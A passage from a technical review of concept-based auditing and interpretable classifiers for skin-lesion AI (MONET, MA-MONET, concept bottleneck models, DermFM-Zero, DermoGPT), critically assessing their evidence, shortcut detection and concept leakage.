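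As a rough calculation, suppose each of 20 weak clusters drew its concepts at random from a list of 48, two of which were correct. At least one cluster would have a correct concept in first place in 57% of trials, in the top two in 82% and in the top three in 93%. MONET's figures are about the same. Real clusters have fewer independent chances, because they come from the same images and tend to produce overlapping lists. CLIP's much lower rates suggest that this effect is large. So MONET is probably doing much better than chance, but 0.89 alone is weak evidence of that. The comparison with CLIP is stronger evidence, because both models named concepts for the same clusters under the same rule.

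The benchmark also didn't penalise false leads. A developer who didn't already know the planted concept would have to read 20 lists, with no way to tell which one contained it.

### Moving a classifier between hospitals

Kim and colleagues then applied MA-MONET to a realistic problem. They trained a classifier on images from one hospital and tested it on images from the other, in both directions. AUROC fell each time, and MA-MONET found clusters of images that the classifier handled poorly and that had concepts related to redness.

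| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, own hospital | AUROC, other hospital | Errors in one red cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | Barcelona | 0.885 | 0.707 | 55 of 74 malignant images classified as benign |
| Barcelona | Vienna | 0.844 | 0.741 | 103 of 197 benign images classified as malignant |

Both kinds of error are consistent with the earlier audit. The classifier trained in Vienna, where red images tend to be benign, missed red cancers in Barcelona, while the one trained in Barcelona misclassified benign red lesions in Vienna as malignant.

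Redness probably doesn't explain all the errors. For the Vienna-trained classifier, the cluster with the highest error rate had the concepts blue, black, gray, pigmented and flat-topped. The difference in cancer rates could also produce errors in the same directions. A classifier trained on images that were 18% malignant may call too few lesions malignant at a hospital where half of them are, whatever their colour. Comparing the miss rates in red and non-red clusters could separate the two explanations.

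A more direct test would be to make the Barcelona images less red and see whether the Vienna-trained classifier detects more cancers. DeGrave and colleagues had used the same kind of colour shift in their audit. The MONET preprint reports no such experiment, so redness remains a plausible explanation.

### From association to cause

MA-MONET finds concepts associated with a classifier's errors, but those concepts don't necessarily cause the errors. Suppose doctors at one clinic put ink on the moles they find hardest to judge. A classifier that ignores ink will still make more mistakes on inked moles because those moles are harder to classify, and MA-MONET may well rank purple ink first among the concepts linked to errors. The developer could then spend months removing ink from the training data without making the classifier more accurate.

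Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a similar objection, and named MA-MONET, in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. Daneshjou, one of MONET's senior authors, is also an author of this paper. The paper gives the example of a model that detects pneumonia from cloudy areas in a chest X-ray and ignores the marker that a hospital puts in the corner. If the marker appears mostly on pneumonia cases in the auditor's own X-rays, a method that looks for correlations will flag it, even though removing it would not change the model's predictions.

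One test of the audit method used drawings of simple shapes. In the training images, one feature always went with the "positive" label, while a second appeared in 10% of positive images and 90% of negative ones. The audit images reversed the second feature's pattern, so that it appeared in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. An audit that reflects what the model learned should still find that the second feature lowers the output.

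Janizek and colleagues' method got the direction of a concept's effect right in 92% of 60 trials. It finds a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the concept, called a concept activation vector, and measures how the output would respond to a small move along that vector. A simpler method, which only correlates CLIP's concept scores with the model's outputs, was right in 18% of trials. When the training and audit images had similar patterns, the simpler method did slightly better.

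The 18% figure comes from a simpler method than MA-MONET. Janizek and colleagues describe this method as "akin to MA-MONET", but it correlates concepts with a model's outputs, while MA-MONET compares clusters with high and low accuracy. A model that rightly ignores a marker will not necessarily make more mistakes on images that contain it. MA-MONET is more likely to be misled by concepts that tend to appear in difficult cases, like the ink in the example above. However, as Janizek and colleagues acknowledge, it has the practical advantage of needing only a model's outputs, so an outsider can use it on a commercial product.

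Audits that use a model's internals can also mislead. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-lesion classifier on ISIC 2019 images, then audited it using images with an added picture of a microscope lens. The classifier had never seen this artefact, so it could not have learned to use it. Yet as the team made the lens more common in the melanoma images, a linear probe, which is a standard method, gave it up to 12% of the total importance. Two versions of concept activation vectors also kept scoring it highly. The team's alternative method estimates how much each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis, and it gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers.

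A concept's name can also mislead an auditor. In skin images, Janizek and colleagues' method ranked the concepts "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) highly, but the best-matching images showed that both actually referred to blue or purple pen marks. The team confirmed this by adding purple dots to generated pictures of skin, which raised the model's estimate of malignancy. Including worked examples in the prompt removed the effect on light skin but not on dark skin.

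### Testing an audit against known answers

Rahman and colleagues have gone furthest in testing concept audits of melanoma classifiers. They cite MONET but did not test it. Their audit uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which they trained on ISIC 2020 images. The model has a control for each of seven features that dermatologists look for in dermoscopic images, including pigment network, blood vessels and a blue-white veil. They move one control from 0 to 1, keep the other settings fixed, and measure how much the classifier's melanoma score changes.

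To test whether the audit gives correct answers, the researchers trained classifiers to detect a single feature, so they knew which adjustment should have the largest effect. They also trained classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which could not have learned anything real about melanoma. They wrote the passing threshold for each test into their code before running it.

The audit failed by its first pass mark because the veil knob did not have the largest effect on the classifier that was supposed to have learned the blue-white veil. The fault was in how the team had trained that classifier. It learned to separate the quarter of images with the highest veil scores from the quarter with the lowest, but hardly any image in the collection has a veil, and only 41 of 33,126 scored 0.5 or more. The two groups therefore differed far more in blood vessels than in veil, and the classifier learned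 that difference. An audit based on concept activation vectors passed this faulty test because its example images were selected using the same scores.

The team then built fairer tests by pairing images that differed in one feature but were similar in the other six. Rahman and colleagues' audit identified the right feature for all 16 of these classifiers, while concept activation vectors did so for 11. The audit also identified the right feature for all 12 classifiers trained on labels from a second model. Those classifiers covered three features, because the fourth, regression (scar-like areas where a lesion has faded), had too few image pairs to test.

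Rahman and colleagues also tried a method closer to MONET's, which uses real images to estimate how strongly each concept score is associated with the classifier's output. It too found the right feature in all 16 cases. But on six real melanoma classifiers, its results disagreed with those from the knobs. Blood vessels had the strongest association with the output, yet turning up the blood vessel knob barely changed it. Among the four knobs that worked best, pigmentation and regression had the largest effects. Their explanation is that pairing removes most of the correlation between features, so a feature's association with the output nearly matches its causal effect. In ordinary training data the features occur together, and a statistical method has to estimate how much each one contributes.

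The knobs aren't a perfect reference. The pigmentation knob changed the veil more than it changed pigmentation, by the second model's measurements. Turning up the blood vessel knob also weakened other features, which seems to have hidden part of the classifiers' response to vessels. No dermatologist checked the generated images, which are only 128 pixels across.

The 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels were perhaps the most useful part of the study. Even for these, 13% of the individual tests were positive and statistically significant, and 11 of the 18 responded most to pigmentation. Ranking pigmentation first is therefore weak evidence about any one classifier. The size of the response was more informative, since in the classifiers trained on real melanoma labels it was about four times the average for the shuffled ones.

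MA-MONET needs the same kind of baseline. A classifier trained on shuffled labels would still have clusters with below-average accuracy, and MA-MONET would probably list concepts for most of them. If "erythema" and "red" often appeared on those lists, finding them in the Vienna and Barcelona clusters would be much weaker evidence. The planted shortcuts would also have to be cleaner than in the original benchmark, with malignant and benign images matched on every other concept, so that only one answer is correct. The benchmark should use expert labels to determine which images have the planted concept, as the original did with SkinCon's, because MONET's own labels would hide its errors.

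Such a test should also check for false alarms by using audit images in which a concept is common among the hard cases and a classifier known to ignore that concept. Finally, researchers would need to change the suspected feature in the images and see whether the errors go away. Ordinary image-editing software can alter redness or a sticker, but altering an ulcer or a plaque would require a generative model, and researchers would have to show that it changed nothing else.

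## Readable classifiers and the case for foundation models as tools of transparency

An audit with MA-MONET starts with a classifier nobody can read and works back from its mistakes. Another option is to build a readable classifier from the start. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which scores an image for named concepts and then predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone. Training a CBM normally requires images with concept labels, which dermatology lacks, so Kim and colleagues used MONET's scores instead. The figures on their CBMs come from the preprint, and the group's GitHub page, suinleelab, has a notebook for building one.

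### From concept scores to a diagnosis

The concept presence score compares a concept with an unfinished sentence. For the CBM, the team compared each concept with its antonyms, so that "asymmetric", for instance, would compete with "symmetric". If s(c) is the image's cosine similarity to the concept and s(rₖ) is its similarity to the kth antonym, the score is

score(c) = e^(λ·s(c)) / [ e^(λ·s(c)) + Σₖ e^(λ·s(rₖ)) ]

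As before, λ controls how extreme the scores are. The team set it by hand to the value that worked best on the training images. An image now scores high only if it matches the concept better than its opposite, so the score is closer to a yes-or-no answer than the presence score is. The result depends on the choice of antonyms, though, and a colour such as blue has no obvious antonym.

A linear model then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. During training, a penalty on the size of the weights (L1 regularisation) pushes the weights of unhelpful concepts to zero, which leaves fewer concepts to read. In this invented example, a total above zero means melanoma.

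| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| Blue | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Regular | −1.5 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| Constant | | | −1.00 |
| **Total** | | | **0.85** |

A dermatologist can see that asymmetry decided this case. If the mole is symmetrical, they can change the first score from 0.9 to 0.1. The total then drops to −0.75, which means benign.

### How well the MONET classifiers did

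Using clinical images, Kim's team built CBMs to separate malignant from benign images in a set of 4,960 and melanomas from look-alikes in a set of 775. The researchers trained on 80% of the images, tested on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits. They used either all 48 SkinCon concepts or 11 that dermatologists had picked.

| Task | AUROC, 11 concepts | AUROC, 48 concepts | Splits won with 11 concepts |
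|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant or benign | 0.805 | 0.854 | 15 of 20 |
| Melanoma or look-alike | 0.892 | 0.896 | 18 of 20 |

The dermatologists based their 11 concepts on a rule for spotting melanoma. The team reused the list for malignancy, which also includes other skin cancers, because no similar rule exists for it. That may be why the shorter list reduced accuracy much more for malignancy than for melanoma.

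The last column counts the splits in which the MONET classifier beat all three baselines: a CBM built on CLIP, a ResNet-50 trained on the same images, and a linear model on the features of a ResNet-50 trained only on everyday photographs. The linear model won all the remaining splits, which suggests that the baselines were fairly weak, since its features came from everyday photographs. A linear model on MONET's own embeddings would have been a more informative baseline because it would show how much accuracy the classifier loses through the bottleneck. The 20 splits also reuse the same images, so 15 wins are much weaker evidence than wins in 15 separate experiments would be.

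The team also compared MONET's scores with SkinCon's expert labels, using the same 48 concepts for both. MONET's CBM did better, but it learned from 3,968 images for malignancy and 620 for melanoma, while the expert-label version had only 1,316 and 294. The expert-label version was improving as the researchers gave it more images. Its labels were also yes-or-no answers, while MONET's scores can take any value between 0 and 1. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the number of labels from the effects of their quality and form. Training MONET's CBM on the same 1,316 images would have removed the difference in number. The result shows that automatic labels for every image can be more useful than expert labels for a third of them, but it doesn't show that MONET's labels are better.

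### Reading the weights

Kim and colleagues checked the melanoma model's weights against the ABCDE rule, which doctors and patients use to look for asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation, large diameter and evolution (change over time). Every concept corresponding to the rule had a positive weight. "Regular" had a negative weight, and "white" and "tiny" had weights close to zero.

This is reassuring, but the test is fairly easy to pass, because the dermatologists chose concepts they expected to predict melanoma. A model that learned anything sensible should get most of the signs right. A single photograph can't show evolution, and it shows diameter only if the picture includes something for scale. The sizes of the weights are harder to interpret than their signs. If asymmetry and irregular borders usually occur together, the L1 penalty may give most of the weight to one and little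 to the other, even though both matter to a doctor.

The weight for "blue" was positive, and the preprint links it to the blue-white veil of some melanomas. That reading is plausible but may be wrong, because the veil is a dermoscopic feature and these were clinical photographs. The weight would look the same whether the model responded to the colour of the lesion or to something else blue in the picture, such as ink.

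### Tests by another group

In *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust*, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2024) ran MONET with a linear classifier on three dermoscopic datasets. They compared it with a CLIP version and with a standard CBM trained on human concept labels. The table gives each method's balanced accuracy in telling melanomas from moles. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would score 50%.

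| Dataset | Training images | MONET | CLIP | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | 160 | 84.1% | 77.8% | 70.1% |
| derm7pt | 346 | 73.1% | 64.5% | 77.6% |
| HAM10000 | 2,646 | 56.0% | 57.5% | 70.8% |

MONET won by a wide margin on the smallest dataset and lost by a similar margin on the largest. Three datasets are too few to establish a trend, but these results are what one would expect if MONET's scores are most useful where expert labels are scarce.

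The MONET classifier did poorly on HAM10000, catching only 20 of the 100 melanomas. This may be partly due to the threshold, since melanomas made up 28% of the training images but half of the test images. A lower threshold would have caught more melanomas but also produced more false alarms. AUROC would have avoided this problem because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

Patrício and colleagues also tried replacing the linear model with a language model, which takes the list of concepts as text and outputs a diagnosis. A clinician can correct the list in words instead of changing numbers. Their best versions used a different concept scorer, ExpLICD, and beat the human-label CBM by 1.5 to 8 percentage points. But this design loses some of the transparency that made CBMs attractive, because a language model has no short list of weights to read.

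### Concept leakage

A CBM is readable only if each score measures the concept it is named for. Concept leakage occurs when the scores also carry other information that helps with the prediction. For example, if "blue" scores rise slightly whenever ink is present, the classifier can use ink even though "ink" is not on its list of concepts. A concept's name can easily mislead, as in Janizek and colleagues' audit, where "tattoo" turned out to mean pen marks.

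Scores like MONET's leave a lot of room for leakage. An image's embedding is a list of 768 numbers, and its similarity to a concept prompt is a weighted sum of them. Given 768 prompts with sufficiently different embeddings, one could solve for the image's whole embedding. A linear model on those similarities could then do anything that a linear model on the embedding could do, whatever words the prompts contained, so the concept names would explain nothing. With 11 or 48 concepts, the scores carry much less of the embedding, but each is still a precise measurement that gives the classifier far more information than an expert's yes-or-no label. Some of MONET's advantage over SkinCon's labels could therefore come from leakage.

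An earlier experiment shows how the problem could arise. In *Towards Concept-Based Interpretability of Skin Lesion Diagnosis Using Vision-Language Models*, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2023) added small layers to CLIP and trained them to match skin images with the names of their diagnoses. They then used the adjusted model to score concepts and combined the scores using melanoma weights from Kim's team. With only 40 to 60 labelled images, several versions performed about as well as MONET. But the training taught the model about diagnoses without showing it what asymmetry looks like. A high score for "asymmetry" may mean only that the lesion resembles a melanoma, which would make the explanation circular.

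Researchers can check for leakage by swapping the concepts for irrelevant words and seeing whether accuracy falls, or by rounding the scores to yes or no. They can also replace some scores with an expert's labels, which should improve the predictions if the classifier uses the concepts as named. The MONET preprint reports none of these checks.

### Finding concepts instead of listing them

Yan and colleagues take a different approach with DermFM-Zero. They argue that a fixed list of human terms may not match what a model has actually learned, so they look for concepts inside the model and name them afterwards. Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original from it. If x is the embedding and h is the longer list, training minimises

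‖reconstruction − x‖² + λ·(sum of the entries of h)

The first term preserves the information. The second keeps most entries in the list at zero, which encourages each entry to respond to a single visual pattern. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The list is eight times as long as the embedding. A linear model with an L1 penalty then selects the entries that help with diagnosis, and an algorithm matches each of these to a term in a medical vocabulary.

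On each of three models, the team compared a classifier that used the full embedding with no bottleneck, a standard CBM, and a classifier that used the discovered concepts. The melanoma task had 827 dermoscopic images, and the malignancy task had 3,056 clinical images. All performance figures are AUROCs.

| Task | Model | Full embedding | Standard CBM | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
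| Melanoma | CLIP | 0.819 | 0.757 | 0.707 |
| Melanoma | MONET | 0.760 | 0.811 | 0.765 |
| Melanoma | DermFM-Zero | 0.947 | 0.911 | 0.939 |
| Malignancy | CLIP | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.765 |
| Malignancy | MONET | 0.627 | 0.786 | 0.559 |
| Malignancy | DermFM-Zero | 0.956 | 0.869 | 0.933 |

The paper's text at one point compares DermFM-Zero's 0.939 with 0.765, which it mistakenly attributes to a MONET baseline that uses a fixed list of concepts. MONET scored 0.765 with discovered concepts and 0.811 with a standard CBM. Most of DermFM-Zero's lead on melanoma comes from the model itself. Replacing MONET with DermFM-Zero in a standard CBM adds 0.100, and switching to discovered concepts adds another 0.028. Discovered concepts made the results worse for CLIP and MONET.

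It seems odd that a linear model on MONET's full embedding did much worse than one on a few concept scores, since the embedding holds more information. On malignancy, the full-embedding model also fell far behind CLIP, the model MONET started from. Elsewhere in the paper, a linear model on MONET's embeddings reached 0.970 on HAM10000, so something in this set-up may have put MONET at a disadvantage.

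In predicting malignancy, the standard CBM using CLIP scored slightly higher than the one using MONET. Kim and colleagues had found the opposite, and CLIP is clearly worse at recognising skin concepts. If the new result holds up, a CBM can predict well from poor concept scores, as one would expect if leakage accounted for part of its performance.

Discovered concepts don't avoid leakage either. The autoencoder is trained to preserve the embedding, so it's no surprise that a classifier built on it performs nearly as well as one with no bottleneck. The concept names are also only best matches, because the algorithm gives every selected entry a different term from the vocabulary, even when none fits well.

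Yan and colleagues also ran a test that went beyond naming the entries. They built training sets in which rulers, purple pen marks or hair appeared with melanoma, and test sets in which the pattern was reversed. They then found the five entries that responded most to each artefact and set them to zero. AUROC rose by 12% to 38%, depending on the artefact. This shows that those entries affected the predictions, whatever they were called. The developer of a MONET CBM can remove the influence of ink in this way only if they included ink in the concept list.

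### Explaining classifiers instead of replacing them

MONET's creators see it mainly as a way to improve other models. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models* gives a regulatory reason for this. Devices based on supervised learning are relatively well established under US Food and Drug Administration guidelines, while those based on foundation models are still far from that point, so a foundation model could be useful right away for inspecting supervised devices. Lee gives a practical reason in the Allen School article, saying that MONET "goes right to the data", so developers can add it to their existing pipelines.

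Lee's point holds up well for auditing. Concept differential analysis needs only two sets of images, and MA-MONET needs only test images with known diagnoses and the classifier's outputs for them. The regulatory point is weaker in dermatology than in medicine generally, because the agency had approved no image-based dermatology model as of February 2024. It also doesn't apply to the CBMs. MONET isn't part of the product in an audit, but every diagnosis from a CBM depends on MONET's scores, so a regulator would have to assess a foundation model.

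MONET is itself a black box, so nobody can read off why it gave a picture 0.9 for "ulcer". This is less of a problem for what an audit reports, because people can check the findings. If MONET links orange stickers to benign lesions, someone can look at a few hundred pictures and confirm it. Missed features are a bigger problem. If MONET can't recognise a feature, the audit will omit it, and the developer may take that as good news. Measuring how often this happens requires expert labels, which remain scarce.

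### A model that diagnoses and explains

DermFM-Zero provides both diagnoses and concepts, so diagnosis may not need to be left to older classifiers. Yan and colleagues tested its diagnoses in three studies with clinicians.

In the first, general practitioners assessed photographs covering 98 skin conditions, then saw the model's top three diagnoses and could revise their answers. The share of cases with the right diagnosis among the doctors' top three rose from about 26% to 48%, and potentially harmful management decisions fell from 40% to 34%. The text gives the number of doctors as 30, but the results table lists 12. No group reassessed the cases without AI, so some of the improvement may come from reconsidering the case.

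The second study compared the model with 1,090 clinicians on 1,117 cases of suspected skin cancer. It scored 71.7%, ahead of the dermatologists' average of 69.4% and the general practitioners' 59.6%. Clinicians with more than three years' experience scored 73% to 74%, slightly above the model. In the third study, 34 clinicians diagnosed lesions from MILK10k, and seeing the model's predictions raised their accuracy from 50% to 61%. Non-experts with AI reached 59%, compared with 55% for experts without it.

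These results support DermFM-Zero as a diagnostic aid, but they don't test its explanations, because the clinicians saw only the predicted diagnoses, not the concepts behind them. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the concepts on clinical decisions is still unknown.

General-purpose models are a less immediate threat to specialised classifiers. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Inception v3, an image network from 2015, on 200 biopsy-proven lesions from MILK10k. Lynch, a dermatologist, had fine-tuned Inception v3 for about twenty minutes on 68,011 skin images. Each model chose among six diagnoses.

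| Correct diagnoses | Inception v3 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 lesions | 125 (62%) | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) |
| 30 melanomas | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| 50 moles | 37 | 16 | 33 |
| 50 seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless warty growths) | 26 | 13 | 6 |

The overall gap is large, but the difference on melanoma is only a few lesions, and the old network still missed more than half of the melanomas. It also had an advantage because its training images came from the ISIC archive, which distributes MILK10k too, although Lynch removed every image of the test lesions and patients. The two general models had no examples to learn from.

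The test is a good reason to keep auditing specialised classifiers, because a small network that anyone can train in twenty minutes remains competitive and can easily learn shortcuts from its training archive. But it doesn't justify preferring old networks, since an older supervised classifier scored 56.6% in DermFM-Zero's second study, about 15 points below DermFM-Zero.

### General models as concept annotators

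Kim predicted in the Allen School article that the approach would carry over from CLIP to more advanced foundation models. Ru, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this in *DermoGPT*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, describe skin images and translate its descriptions into standard terms, including SkinCon's. They used the results to train DermoGPT, which describes a lesion's features before naming a diagnosis. The full training collection has 211,243 images.

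So a general model has taken over MONET's task, but its labels may not be very good. On multiple-choice questions about visible features, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 39% right for dermoscopic images and 67% for clinical ones, while dermatologists got 83% and 92%. DermoGPT, whose labels Gemini wrote, did better than Gemini at 57% and 77%, but still well below the dermatologists. Newer general models may do better, though developers would need expert labels to find out.

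DermoGPT's descriptions also explain less than a CBM's scores do. Ru and colleagues call their design a concept bottleneck, but the model has access to the image when it names the diagnosis, so the diagnosis doesn't have to follow from the description. They tried to link the two by rewarding accurate descriptions during training, with most of that reward available only when the diagnosis was close to correct. When they rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting, the score for detailed descriptions fell from 41.7 to 35.1, below its level before this stage of training.
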